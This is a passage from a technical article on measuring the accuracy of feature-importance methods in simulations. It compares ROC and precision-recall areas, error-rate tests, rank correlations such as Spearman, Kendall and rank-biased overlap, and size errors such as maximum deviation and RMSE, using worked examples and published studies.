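| Ranking | F1 at 10 | ROC area | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten nulls first, then the ten drivers | 0 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| Nine drivers first, the tenth in place 100 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
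| Nine drivers first, the tenth in last place | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The first ranking has an ROC area of 0.99 because every driver ranks above 980 of the 990 nulls, yet a biologist who followed up its top ten features would find no true drivers. The precision-recall area reflects this problem, but it hardly depends on how far down a missed driver lies. Moving the tenth driver from place 100 to last place lowers the precision-recall area by only 0.01, but lowers the ROC area by 0.09.

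The precision-recall area also depends on how many nulls the researcher adds. Suppose that 90% of the drivers and 5% of the nulls score above some cutoff. With 10 drivers and 40 nulls, 9 drivers and 2 nulls pass, so precision is 0.82. With 990 nulls, about 50 pass and precision drops to 0.15, although the method separates the two groups equally well and the ROC curve is the same. *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) warns that a precision-recall curve misrepresents the population if the sampling design fixed the share of positives. In a simulation the researcher always fixes this share, so precision-recall areas from simulations with different numbers of nulls are not comparable.

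*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) disputes the common advice to prefer the precision-recall area when one class is rare. It argues that the ROC area means the same thing at any degree of imbalance, and that the extra weight the precision-recall area puts on mistakes among the highest scores is not desirable in general. For importance scores, that weight often makes sense because people tend to follow up the top-ranked features.

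Li and Melikechi's simulation shows that a score can have a fairly high ROC area and still fail systematically. They drew 200 rows with 25 continuous and 25 binary features, and made five of each kind drivers. They then tested a random forest's impurity scores, which are specific to trees but can be checked against a list of drivers like any other score. A tree can split 200 rows in 199 places along a continuous feature but in only one place along a binary feature, so continuous features that aren't drivers get many more chances to fit noise.

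With independent features and a linear formula, the forest's mean ROC area over 100 trials was 0.80. A forest that ranked every continuous feature above every binary one, and made no other mistake, would score 0.75. Li and Melikechi found that the forest regularly ranked all 25 continuous features first. Their remedy, jittering, adds a tiny amount of random noise to each binary column so that it has as many possible split points as a continuous one. This raised the area to 0.94, or to 0.96 with fresh noise for each tree. When each continuous feature had a correlated binary partner, jittering raised the area from 0.71 to 0.86, or to 0.88 with fresh noise for each tree. It made little difference to the rankings from XGBoost, a boosted-tree method.

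Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, used the precision-recall area to study correlated features. They simulated seven formulas and ran each setting 250 times. One formula was $Y = X_1 + X_2 + \varepsilon$, where the two drivers had a correlation of 0.4 with each other and a proxy $X_3$ had a correlation of 0.8 with both. Because the proxy shares information with both drivers, it predicts $Y$ better on its own than either driver does.

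With 100 discrete features, 5,000 rows and little noise, an ordinary forest had a mean precision-recall area of 0.417. A ranking that puts the proxy, $X_3$, first and the two drivers next has exactly this area, so the forest apparently made this one mistake in nearly every run. The ROC area of such a ranking would be 0.99. The ranking is wrong only when judged against a list of drivers, since $X_3$ has the highest marginal score.

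Local sample weighting changes how the forest chooses its splits. Before evaluating a feature, the algorithm reweights the rows to make that feature roughly uncorrelated with the others. This raised the area to 0.999, but the improvement depended on the data. The area reached only 0.656 with continuous features and stayed at 0.417 with 500 rows of discrete features. Both forests scored close to 1 on the three formulas that had a single driver or drivers in separate correlated groups.

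### The gap between drivers and the rest

Once every driver outranks every non-driver, both areas equal 1 and cannot distinguish between methods any further. Fröhlich and colleagues ran into this ceiling when they trained neural networks on data with 1,000 features and 7 drivers. They therefore rescaled each set of scores to run from 0 to 1 and computed the score gap:

$$\text{gap} = \min_{j \in S} \varphi_j - \max_{j \notin S} \varphi_j.$$

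This is the score of the weakest driver minus that of the strongest non-driver. If it is positive, some cutoff separates the two groups perfectly. A wide gap helps an analyst who doesn't know the number of drivers, because it makes the right cutoff easier to see. The averages over 100 runs were:

| Formula | Area, ordinary training | Area, local weighting | Gap, ordinary training | Gap, local weighting |
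|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of drivers | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.193 | 0.213 |
| Sum of thresholds | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.293 | 0.313 |
| Products of thresholds | 0.970 | 0.983 | 0.009 | 0.064 |

In the first row, local weighting and ordinary training have equal precision-recall areas, but local weighting has the wider gap. In the last row, both areas look high, although ordinary training has almost no gap on average.

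The gap depends on only two features, so a single null feature that scores high by chance can change it a lot. It also depends on the type of score. In the example with $Y = 2X_1 + X_2 + \varepsilon$, the rescaled perfect scores have a gap of 0.25 under LOCO but 0.5 under mean absolute SHAP. The gap is therefore better suited to comparing two ways of training a model under the same score, as Fröhlich and colleagues did, than to comparing different scores.

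### Tests with error control

Some methods attach a significance test to each feature, so that the analyst can set a tolerated error rate instead of choosing $k$. The features that pass are called discoveries. By repeating the simulation, a researcher can measure how often the method goes wrong:

- The false positive rate is the share of tests on non-drivers that wrongly declare the feature important. At a significance level of 5%, it should be at most 5%.
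- The family-wise error rate is the share of replications with at least one false discovery. *Hierarchical Variable Importance with Statistical Control for Medical Data-Based Prediction* (2025) estimates it over 100 repetitions and reports it alongside the ROC area.
- The false discovery rate is the share of discoveries that are false, averaged over replications. A replication without discoveries counts as zero.
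- Power is the share of drivers that the method finds, also averaged over replications.

A method can have an acceptable false positive rate and still produce mostly false discoveries. With 990 null features, a rate of 5% produces about 50 false positives. Even if the method also finds all 10 drivers, roughly 83% of its discoveries are false. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the significance level by the number of features, which reduces power.

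If a test wrongly flags a particular null 5% of the time, the standard error of the estimated rate is 2.2 percentage points after 100 replications and 0.5 points after 2,000.

The average can also hide what happens in individual runs. Wen, Ren and Zou (2026), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Model-Agnostic Importance Measures*, tested LOCO with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard way to keep the false discovery rate below a target. With 400 rows, 250 features and a target of 20%, the average false discovery rate was 14.6% and the average power 16.2%. But the method tended to select either nothing or nearly everything, because the estimated scores of the nulls depended on the same random fluctuations and so crossed the threshold together. An analyst has only one dataset and could easily get a bad run, which is a good reason to report the spread as well as the average.

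Averaging over all non-drivers can be misleading too. Mi and colleagues separated non-drivers that were correlated with a driver from those that were not. At a correlation of 0.8, their permutation test for random forests flagged 31.6% of the correlated non-drivers with 1,000 rows and 75.3% with 5,000 rows. It flagged about 4% and 3% of the uncorrelated ones, within the 5% significance level. More data made the test worse at distinguishing drivers from the non-drivers correlated with them.

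Li and Melikechi also combined their importance scores with a selection procedure that aims for a chosen false discovery rate. With the ordinary forest, at all but the smallest targets, the procedure selected all 25 continuous features and no binary ones. It found 5 of the 10 true drivers, a recall of 0.5, and 20 of its 25 selections were false, a false discovery rate of 0.8. Jittering greatly reduced the false discoveries. It also helped XGBoost, whose false discovery rate had tended to exceed the target but now stayed within it, with relatively high recall. The ROC areas had not shown this improvement.

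Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn (2026), in *AICO*, tested a method that needs no retraining. AICO replaces a feature's value with a typical one, such as the mean, and checks whether the prediction error rises in more than half of the test rows. Their simulation had 12 drivers, some of which acted through products or curves, and 7 nulls. They compared AICO with LOCO and with two tests that draw replacement values from an estimated conditional distribution. Over 1,000 trials with 10,000 training rows and 5,000 test rows, the results at the 5% level were:

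| Test | Drivers found | Nulls wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AICO | 100% | 1.7% |
| Holdout randomization test | 100% | 5.1% |
| Conditional permutation test | 100% | 6.4% |
| LOCO | 100% | 10.3% |

All four tests found every driver in every trial, so this formula was too easy to reveal differences in power. The tests did differ in their false positives. Of AICO's 120 false positives, 94 came from two null features with a correlation of 0.85. Setting only one of these features to its mean creates unrealistic rows, as shuffling does, and the network's predictions on such rows are unreliable.

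Giesecke and colleagues also ran 2,000 trials with a million training rows each, and AICO flagged these two nulls in 117 and 118 of them. When they replaced each continuous feature with a value predicted from the other features, and averaged three networks, the counts fell to 0 and 1. In a harder version of the simulation, with a yes-or-no outcome, the original method missed each of three drivers in 6% to 8% of trials and flagged individual nulls in 2% to 6%.

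AICO's guarantee covers only the fitted model. That model may rely slightly on a null feature, so a false discovery judged against the formula doesn't always violate the guarantee. To check the guarantee, Giesecke and colleagues kept only networks for which masking the null feature did not raise the error in most rows, and applied the test to 10,000 fresh test sets per network. At the 5% level, the average rejection rate was at most 3.2% for every null feature.

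## Correlation between estimated and true scores

When a simulation supplies exact true scores, and not just a list of drivers, a researcher can also test whether a method puts the features in the right order, or whether its scores rise in proportion to the true ones. Researchers usually do this with a correlation coefficient between the estimated scores $\varphi$ and the true scores $\psi$, computed across the features. The coefficient ranges from −1 to 1, and three versions are common.

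### Pearson, Spearman and Kendall

Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j (\varphi_j - \bar\varphi)(\psi_j - \bar\psi)}{\sqrt{\sum_j (\varphi_j - \bar\varphi)^2 \, \sum_j (\psi_j - \bar\psi)^2}},$$

where the bars denote averages over the features. It equals 1 whenever $\varphi_j = a + b\psi_j$ with a positive $b$, so it ignores shift and scale. This is convenient when two methods measure importance in different units. In the tiny three-feature example, permutation importance gave every feature twice its LOCO score, so the two correlate perfectly. But a method that added 5 to every score, including those of the nulls, would also get a correlation of 1.

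The largest score can dominate Pearson's correlation. Suppose five features have true scores of 10, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and a method returns 10, 0, 1, 2 and 3. The method scores the first feature correctly and ranks the other four in reverse order, yet Pearson's correlation is 0.84.

Spearman's correlation replaces each score with its rank and then applies Pearson's formula to the ranks. Tied features each get the average of the positions they occupy, called a midrank. If there are no ties and $d_j$ is the difference between the two ranks of feature $j$, the formula simplifies to

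$$r_S = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{p(p^2-1)}.$$

Kendall's correlation compares the features in pairs. A pair is concordant if both sets of scores put it in the same order, and discordant if they put it in opposite orders. The version called tau-b corrects for ties:

$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(N - T_\varphi)(N - T_\psi)}}.$$

Here $C$ and $D$ are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, $N = p(p-1)/2$ is the total number of pairs, and $T_\varphi$ and $T_\psi$ are the numbers of pairs tied in each set of scores. Without ties, a value of 0.6 means the method orders 80% of the pairs correctly.

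In the five-feature example, Spearman's correlation is 0 and Kendall's is −0.2. Both depend only on ranks, so changing the true scores from 3, 2 and 1 to 100, 2 and 1 does not affect them. This makes them suitable for comparing methods whose scores are not proportional. In the tiny example, mean absolute SHAP and LOCO have a rank correlation of 1, but their Pearson correlation is only 0.96 even though the model is perfect.

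Kendall's coefficient is usually closer to zero than Spearman's for the same rankings. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen report both for 11 combinations of formula and importance definition. For one of their models, Spearman's coefficient is 0.92 and Kendall's is 0.85 on one combination, and they are 0.81 and 0.72 on another. The six models rank in the same order under both coefficients in all 11 combinations, except where two models were almost tied. The choice of coefficient therefore rarely changes which model ranks first, but a Spearman value from one study is not comparable with a Kendall value from another.

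### How tied nulls distort a rank correlation

Simulated data often contain many null features, whose true scores are exactly zero. For example, a simulation might have three drivers, with true scores of 3, 2 and 1, and seven nulls. A method might score the drivers 1, 2 and 3, reversing their order, and give every null a score of 0.

The nulls tie for the bottom seven positions, so each has a midrank of 4 in both rankings. The drivers have true ranks of 10, 9 and 8 and estimated ranks of 8, 9 and 10. The squared deviations from the average rank of 5.5 add up to 54.5 in each ranking, and the products of the deviations add up to 50.5, so Spearman's correlation is 50.5 / 54.5 = 0.93. Over the three drivers alone, the correlation is −1.

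The correlation is high because most of the variation in rank is between the drivers and the nulls. If a method ranks every driver above the nulls and gives the nulls equal scores, Spearman's coefficient is at least 0.93 whatever the order of the drivers, and averages 0.96 if that order is random.

Random error in the estimates causes the opposite problem. Suppose a second method scores the drivers correctly at 3, 2 and 1, but gives each of the seven nulls a slightly different score between −0.03 and 0.03. This result is nearly perfect for any practical purpose, but its Spearman correlation is 0.81, lower than that of the method that reversed the drivers.

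| Order of drivers | Nulls | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall's tau-b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | All at 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reversed | All at 0 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Correct | Slightly different | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Reversed | Slightly different | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

Small differences between the scores of null features hardly change Pearson's correlation, but in both rank correlations a difference of 0.01 between two null features counts as a full step in the ranking.

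The size of the penalty depends only on the number of ties. If $m$ of the $p$ features have tied true scores, and a method orders everything else correctly but gives the tied features different scores, then Spearman's correlation is

$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{m^3 - m}{p^3 - p}}.$$

This ceiling falls quickly as the share of nulls rises. In *A systematic evaluation of high-dimensional, ensemble-based regression for exploring large model spaces*, Shankar, Szpakowski and colleagues (2015) simulated outcomes from measurements of gut microbes in mice. They gave non-zero coefficients to 2%, 3% or 4% of the roughly 190 variables in their bacterial data, then computed Spearman's correlation over all variables. A method that ranked every driver correctly but gave all the nulls different scores would reach only about 0.35 with 4% drivers and about 0.25 with 2%. Correlations from simulations with different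 shares of nulls are therefore not comparable.

The ceiling also favours methods that return exact zeros. Some of the methods that Shankar and colleagues compared score a variable by how often a regression selects it in 100 subsamples, so many null variables can tie at zero. Others average over 9,000 draws of the model, which makes small differences between null variables more likely. Any difference in Spearman's correlation between the two kinds of method could therefore come partly from these ties rather than from how they rank the drivers.

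### Leaving the nulls out

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen exclude the nulls from both rank correlations. They argue that because nulls make up 60% of the features in every scenario, a correlation over all features would mostly reflect whether the nulls ranked at the bottom as a group. They keep the proxies, even for conditional importance, under which every proxy has a true score of zero.

A correlation computed without the nulls doesn't reflect false alarms. If a method scores the drivers at 3, 2 and 1 and a null at 10, its correlation over the drivers is still 1. A researcher who leaves the nulls out therefore needs a second measure that includes them. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen use F1 and a measure of size error.

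Leaving out the nulls also doesn't remove ties among the other features. All coefficients in the linear formula are 1, so features with the same role have the same true score. With 50 features, 20 are not null: ten that enter the formula in averaged pairs, five that enter it alone, and five proxies. A method that gives every feature a different score can reach a Spearman correlation of at most 0.92, even if it ranks every unequal pair correctly. In the scenarios with ten features, the maximum is 0.95.

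For LOCO on the linear formula, the published average Spearman correlations were 0.92 to 0.93 for the elastic net (a penalised linear regression) and the two tabular foundation models. The average ceiling over the same scenarios is 0.93, so these models could hardly have scored higher. The same calculation for Kendall's tau-b gives a ceiling of 0.86, and the three models reached 0.85 to 0.86.

A researcher could avoid the ceiling by counting only pairs of features whose true scores differ and reporting the share that the method orders correctly. The method would then not be penalized for breaking ties. But this would not solve the first problem. In the ten-feature example, 21 of the 24 unequal pairs consist of a driver and a null, so the method that reversed the drivers would still order 88% of the pairs correctly. Pairs with nearly equal true scores, which some test formulas contain by design,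 would also still count in full.

### Weighting the top of the list

Swapping the first two features lowers Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients by as much as swapping the last two. The first swap matters much more to someone who will follow up only the top-ranked features. Three measures give more weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking.

Savage scores replace the rank. The feature in position $i$ from the top of $p$ features gets

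$$\mathrm{Sa}_i = \sum_{j=i}^{p} \frac{1}{j},$$

and the measure is Pearson's correlation between the two sets of Savage scores. For five features the scores are 2.28, 1.28, 0.78, 0.45 and 0.20, so the step from first to second is four times the step from fourth to fifth.

Weighted Kendall gives each pair of features a weight $w_{ij}$. A common choice is the sum of the reciprocals of their positions, so the top two features have a weight of 1 + 1/2 = 1.5 and the fourth and fifth a weight of 1/4 + 1/5 = 0.45. Without ties,

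$$\tau_w = \frac{\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\, s_{ij}}{\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is 1 for a concordant pair and −1 for a discordant one.

Rank-biased overlap compares the top of the two lists at every depth. Let $A_d$ be the share of features that the two top-$d$ lists have in common. Then

$$\mathrm{RBO} = (1-q)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} q^{\,d-1} A_d,$$

where $q$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the researcher chooses. A small $q$ puts nearly all the weight on the first few positions. The sum continues past the end of the lists, where the overlap is complete and $A_d = 1$.

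For example, suppose a method ranks five features correctly except that it swaps two neighbours. If it swaps the first two, the top-1 lists have nothing in common and all the others agree, so with $q = 0.5$ the overlap is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If it swaps the last two, only the top-4 lists differ, and they still share three of four features, so the overlap falls by 0.5 × 0.5³ × 0.25, or about 0.02.

| Measure | First two swapped | Last two swapped |
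|---|---|---|
| Spearman | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Kendall | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Savage scores | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| Weighted Kendall | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Rank-biased overlap, $q = 0.5$ | 0.50 | 0.98 |

Savage scores also partly solve the problem of tied nulls without leaving any feature out. If tied features share the average of their Savage scores, the method that reversed the three drivers gets 0.64, and the method that ranked the drivers correctly but gave the nulls slightly different scores gets 0.94. Spearman's coefficient put these two methods in the wrong order.

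The choice between an ordinary and a top-weighted measure can affect a result more than any other design choice. In *The battle of total-order sensitivity estimators*, Puy, Becker and colleagues (2020) tested eight formulas for the total-order index, which measures how much an input of a computer model contributes to the variance of its output. With independent inputs and no noise, the index equals conditional importance divided by the output variance. They randomly varied the number of inputs (3 to 100), the number of model runs (10 to 1,000), the test function and the input distributions. They also randomly used either Kendall's tau-b, an ordinary measure, or the correlation of Savage scores, a top-weighted one. This let them calculate how much each choice contributed to the variation in the results.

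The choice of measure alone accounted for 20% to 30% of the variance in the correlations, depending on the formula under test. No other setting had a larger effect on its own. All eight formulas did better on average with Savage scores, probably in part because the test functions concentrated about 80% of the effects in 20% of the inputs. The many unimportant inputs were hard to rank, and tau-b counts mistakes among them as heavily as mistakes among the important ones.

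Alonso and Carbó (2022), in *Accuracy of Explanations of Machine Learning Models for Credit Decisions*, chose rank-biased overlap because they thought a financial supervisor would care most about the leading features. They simulated 250 sets of loan data with 45 to 100 features each and compared mean absolute SHAP with permutation importance, using two values of $q$. By their calculation, the top ten features carry 27% of the weight at $q = 0.99$ and 78% at $q = 0.925$. The average overlaps with the true ranking were:

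| Model | $q$ | SHAP | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.99 | 0.897 | 0.861 |
| XGBoost | 0.925 | 0.663 | 0.564 |
| Neural network | 0.99 | 0.840 | 0.836 |
| Neural network | 0.925 | 0.558 | 0.555 |

For XGBoost, SHAP's lead grew from 0.04 to 0.10 when the measure concentrated on the top of the list. The differences for the neural network were not statistically significant.

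The absolute values are harder to interpret, because rank-biased overlap has no fixed value for chance. Two random orderings of $p$ features have an average overlap of

$$\frac{1 - q^p}{p(1-q)}.$$

With 71 features, the median in these datasets, the overlap expected by chance is 0.72 at $q = 0.99$ and 0.19 at $q = 0.925$. The overlap of 0.840 at $q = 0.99$ is therefore a smaller improvement on chance than the overlap of 0.558 at $q = 0.925$.

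The true ranking is also open to question. Alonso and Carbó gave each feature four defects: overlap between its distributions for defaulters and non-defaulters, random noise, misplaced values and missing values. They added up the four amounts and ranked the features from the lowest sum to the highest. But a tenth more missing values doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy as much as a tenth more overlap, so this order doesn't follow from any of the definitions based on predictive value. Even a flawless method might therefore produce a ranking whose overlap with the true one is below 1.

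### Few features, constant scores and negative signs

With few features, a rank correlation can take only a few values. Swapping two neighbours in an otherwise perfect ranking lowers Spearman's coefficient by 0.1 with five features and 0.2 with four, but by only 0.0001 with 50. High values are also more likely to occur by chance. A random ordering reaches 0.9 or more in 5 of 120 cases with five features, and 0.8 or more in one case in six with four. Leaving out the null features can reduce a ranking to this size. The ten-feature scenarios of Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, for example, contain only four other features. A single correlation over so few features is weak evidence that the scores are accurate. Even with many features, a correlation can't show whether two neighbours in the ranking differ by more than random error, which requires confidence intervals for the ranks.

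A correlation is undefined if either set of scores is constant, because its formula then divides zero by zero. The true scores can be constant by design, as the marginal scores are when the formula that generates the outcome consists only of products, and then there is no ordering to recover. In this case, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen add up the absolute estimated scores and divide the sum by the variance of the outcome, with zero as the ideal result.

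The estimated scores can be constant too. On the formula made of products, the elastic net often selected no features, which gave every feature a LOCO score of zero. Its rank correlation was undefined in 288 of 600 replications. In 262 of these, all scores were zero. In the other 26, the drivers and proxies all had the same score, but at least one null feature had a different one.

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen average over the replications in which the correlation is defined and report how many they left out. Readers need that count because a method that returned all zeros in half of the replications and had a correlation of 0.9 in the rest would average 0.9, although half of its users would learn nothing. Counting undefined cases as zero would give 0.45, which is closer to a user's experience, but it treats a method that returns all zeros the same as one that ranks at random.

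Whether to take absolute values of negative scores before ranking depends on what the sign means. A regression coefficient of −0.8 indicates a strong negative effect. Half of the drivers in the simulation by Shankar and colleagues had negative coefficients, so the team ranked the coefficients by absolute value. If five features have coefficients of 0.9, −0.8, 0, 0 and 0, and a method correctly scores them 0.9, 0.8, 0, 0 and 0, Spearman's correlation with the absolute coefficients is 1. With the signed coefficients it is only 0.25, because the second driver then ranks below the three features with no effect.

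A negative LOCO or permutation score means the model predicted slightly better without the feature. The true score can't be below zero, so the negative value is estimation error, and the feature belongs at the bottom of the ranking. Taking absolute values would rank a null with a score of −0.5 above a driver with a score of 0.3. Estimation error can also reverse a whole ranking. Puy and colleagues found that four of their eight formulas sometimes produced negative correlations with the true order. For two of these formulas, between a quarter and three quarters of the estimated indices in such cases were negative, which is impossible for the true index.

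### Averaging over replications

Each replication gives one correlation, and the usual summary is their plain average. Some researchers average correlations with Fisher's transformation instead. They convert each correlation $r$ to

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},$$

average the $z$ values and convert the result back. For correlations of 0.2 and 0.95, the plain average is 0.58 and the Fisher average is 0.77. The transformation is designed for samples that all estimate one underlying correlation. In a simulation, the correlation in each replication is itself the outcome of interest, so the plain average seems the better choice. Fisher's $z$ is also infinite at a correlation of 1, which is common when a ranking has only four or five features.

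The result depends on whether the researcher averages the correlations or the scores across replications. Suppose the true scores are 3, 2 and 1, and two replications give estimates of 3, 1 and 2 and of 2, 3 and 1. Spearman's correlation with the truth is 0.5 in each replication, but the average scores are 2.5, 2 and 1.5, which have a correlation of 1. Averaging the scores first shows whether the method is correct on average over many datasets. Averaging the correlations shows how well it does on a single dataset, which matters more to an analyst.

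With 50 replications, the average Spearman correlation in Yasenov and Adams-Cohen's scenarios had a median random error of 0.003 for conditional importance and 0.026 for Shapley importance. The largest error in any scenario was 0.13. A gap of 0.01 or 0.02 between two models in a single scenario is therefore often random error.

An average correlation near zero can also conceal rankings that are good in some scenarios and systematically wrong in others. For marginal importance on the formula with mixed curves, the elastic net had an average Spearman correlation of −0.03, which looks like random ranking. But the standard error across the 12 scenarios was 0.16, which implies a standard deviation of 0.56. The formula may explain this variation. In the ten-feature scenarios, it has two terms: the squared average of two features, which a linear model can't represent, and a sine curve in a third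 feature, which a linear model can partly approximate. When the two features in the squared term are uncorrelated, each has a true marginal score of 0.13, compared with 0.50 for the sine feature, so a linear model should correctly rank the sine feature first. At a correlation of 0.9, their scores each rise to 1.63, and the linear model should rank the features largely in the wrong order.

### Agreement between two methods

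On real data, researchers often correlate the scores of two methods with each other instead. In *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) proposed a way to split a model's predictions into the separate effects of single features and of combinations. They ranked features by the size of their separate effects and compared the rankings with those from three versions of SHAP on five real datasets. The average Spearman correlations were 0.91, 0.93 and 0.93. Ferrere and colleagues note that this agreement does not establish accuracy against a ground truth.

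A high correlation can come from a shared error, as in the test against a random forest's impurity scores. In each comparison here, both methods explained the same fitted model. If that model had relied on a proxy instead of the driver, both methods would have ranked the proxy high, and their scores would have correlated just as strongly.

Knowing one method's accuracy only partly determines the accuracy of another method that agrees with it. If two rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.93, and the first has a correlation of 0.5 with the truth, the second can have any correlation with the truth from 0.15 to 0.78. If the first ranking's accuracy is unknown, the 0.93 gives no information about the accuracy of either.

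Disagreement is more informative if the two methods have the same target, because at least one of them must then be wrong. The lowest correlation that Ferrere and colleagues found was 0.76, on a dataset of bike rentals with eight features. One feature accounts for the gap. SHAP ranked it third and their method ranked it seventh, while the other features were in the same order under both. But the two methods have slightly different targets, so both rankings could be correct. Their method counts only a feature's separate effect, whereas SHAP also includes a share of its interactions.

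## Maximum score deviation and other measures of size

A method can rank every feature correctly and still misjudge how much each one matters. This is harmless if the user only wants an ordered list, but not if the user reads the scores as amounts, as a hospital might when deciding whether a blood test improves diagnosis enough to justify its price. For that use, a researcher has to check how far the estimated scores are from the true ones.

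### Three ways to sum up the errors

Maximum score deviation is the largest absolute error over all $p$ features:

$$\Delta = \max_j |\varphi_j - \psi_j|.$$

The two common alternatives, mean absolute error (MAE) and root mean squared error (RMSE), average over the features:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_j |\varphi_j - \psi_j|, \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{p}\sum_j (\varphi_j - \psi_j)^2}.$$

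Suppose that five features have true scores of 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10 and 0. Two methods estimate these scores. In a third set of scores, used for comparison, every feature has the same share regardless of the data.

| Estimated scores | Spearman | Maximum deviation | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A: 0.80, 0.10, 0.06, 0.04, 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.158 |
| Method B: 0.48, 0.25, 0.12, 0.13, 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.023 |
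| Equal shares: 0.20 each | undefined | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.170 |

Method A has a perfect rank correlation, but it assigns the first feature 80% of the total instead of 50%. Its maximum deviation is no smaller than that of the equal shares. Method B swaps the third and fourth features, whose true scores are only 0.05 apart, but is otherwise close to the true scores.

For any set of errors,

$$\text{MAE} \le \text{RMSE} \le \Delta \le \sqrt{p}\cdot\text{RMSE}.$$

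All but the last are equal when every feature has an error of the same size, and the last two are equal when a single feature has all the error. The ratio of RMSE to MAE therefore roughly indicates how concentrated the errors are. When Yasenov and Adams-Cohen compared single-feature scores with the marginal truth on their linear formula, XGBoost had an average MAE of 0.067 and an RMSE of 0.076, so many features shared the error. The elastic net's LOCO scores on the formula made of products had an MAE of 0.117 and an RMSE of 0.214, so a few features had most of the error.

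They report no maximum, but the inequality bounds it. TabPFN-3, one of their two tabular foundation models, had an average RMSE of 0.045 for SAGE on the linear formula with ten features, so its average maximum deviation must lie between 0.045 and 0.142.

"Maximum score deviation" is not a standard name. The same quantity is also called maximum absolute error, worst-case error and L-infinity error. The last name comes from the L-infinity norm, which is the largest absolute value in a list. *A Note on "Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value"* (2023) uses this norm for scores of training examples instead of features. If none of the $N$ scores is off by more than $\varepsilon/\sqrt{N}$, the square root of the summed squared errors is at most $\varepsilon$. *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting For High-Dimensional, Assumption-Free Inference* (2016) constructs an "$L_\infty$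 ball" for LOCO scores, a single margin of error that applies to all features at once.

Simulation studies often report an average error instead. Puy and colleagues write that researchers have typically preferred the estimator with the smaller mean absolute error (MAE). They consider MAE appropriate when the aim is to get close to the true values, and recommend rank measures when the aim is to order the inputs or screen out unimportant ones. The choice of measure changed which estimators came in their own top three. A formula by Razavi and Gupta was among the three most accurate for ranking, but a formula by Azzini and Rosati replaced it when they measured closeness to the true values.

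Measures of size can also distinguish between methods that both find the drivers. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) computed LOCO scores from ten versions of a tabular foundation model, using three standard test formulas with 20 features and 512 rows. Combining the ten models and scoring the result gave a much lower mean squared error than scoring the models separately. The ROC area was nearly perfect either way, so testing only whether the scores find the drivers would not have revealed the improvement.

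A measure that a paper calls a "distance" may not measure size. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) refers to the distance to ground-truth Shapley values for single predictions, but it uses Pearson's correlation, which ignores scale.

### Putting the scores on a common scale

Subtracting one score from another makes sense only if both are in the same units. Sometimes the conversion is known. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) tests permutation-type scores whose true values are twice the total-order index, so it doubles the index before comparing the two. Without the doubling, a correct score of 0.6 would appear to be off by 0.3.

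When no such factor exists, researchers rescale both sets of scores. There are three common ways:

- Divide each set by its sum, so that the scores add up to 1.
- Divide each set by its largest score, so that the top feature gets 1.
- Divide both sets by the variance of the outcome.

The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two methods. Suppose the true scores are 5, 2.5, 1.5, 1 and 0, and the outcome has a variance of 12.5. Method C returns half of every true score. Method D returns 4 instead of 5 for the first feature and the correct score for each of the others.

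| Scale | Maximum deviation of C | Maximum deviation of D |
|---|---|---|
| Scores sum to 1 | 0 | 0.056 |
| Largest score is 1 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Divided by outcome variance | 0.20 | 0.08 |

C is perfect on the first two scales because they measure only the proportions between features. It is much worse than D on the third because it misses half of the predictive value. The scale also affects which feature appears to have the error. When the largest score is set to 1, D's error moves from the first feature to the second, which D had estimated correctly. This scale cannot show an error in the top feature's score if the method ranks the right feature first.

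Normalising the scores to sum to 1 also removes a useful check on their total. Du and colleagues report the total estimated importance beside the individual scores because, in one of their simulations, it should be close to 25, the variance that the formula contributes. After normalising, a reader could not tell a total of 12 from a total of 25.

Dividing each score by the outcome variance keeps this information, and an error in one feature's score doesn't affect the others. *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (2020) scales its true scores this way. They are about 0.29, 0.23, 0.19, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01 for six features and zero for the rest, so the features together explain about 77% of the variance. But the paper compares the estimates with the truth by correlation, which lets it include mean absolute SHAP, a score in different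 units.

Rescaling cannot correct for a difference in targets, as the proxy example showed. Even in the three-feature example, where the features are independent, the perfect model's LOCO and mean absolute SHAP scores have a maximum deviation of 0.13 after each set is scaled to sum to 1.

Dividing scores by the outcome variance seems the best default when a method and the truth have the same target under squared loss. Scaling them to sum to 1 is suitable when only the proportions matter.

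True scores also cannot be scaled to sum to 1 when they are all zero, as the marginal scores are on the formula made only of products. For that formula, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen divided the total of the absolute estimates by the outcome variance. The result averaged 0.07 for TabPFN-3 and 6.5 for XGBoost. Dividing each set of estimates by its own absolute total would have made both figures 1.

### Negative scores

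Estimated scores can fall below zero even when true scores cannot, which complicates the scaling. For example, with the same true scores of 5, 2.5, 1.5, 1 and 0, a method might score every feature correctly except the null feature, which it scores at −2.

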